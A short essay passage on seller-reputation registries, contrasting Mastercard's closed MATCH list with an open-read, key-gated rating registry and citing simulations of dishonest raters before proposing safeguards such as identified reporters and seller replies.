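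Honest sellers have the most to lose from a closed list. Only financial institutions and companies acting for them can search Mastercard's MATCH database, and Stripe doesn't tell its customers what it contains. A shop may learn that it is listed only when a payment company rejects the shop. It then has to find the bank that listed it, if necessary by asking Mastercard.

A registry has good reason to check who is reporting, even if it lets anyone look up a seller. Anyone can read Cairn's ratings, but only users with a key can submit them. In the simulations, agents that gave every honest partner the worst rating did almost no damage while they were a small minority. As they approached half of the raters, the system wrongly flagged nearly everyone.

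Open queries allow free-riding, but the registry could charge for bulk access while letting any agent look up one seller at a time. It could accept reports only from buyers it can identify. A listed seller that proved it controlled its domain could see the complaint and the evidence, with the buyer's name removed, and reply.
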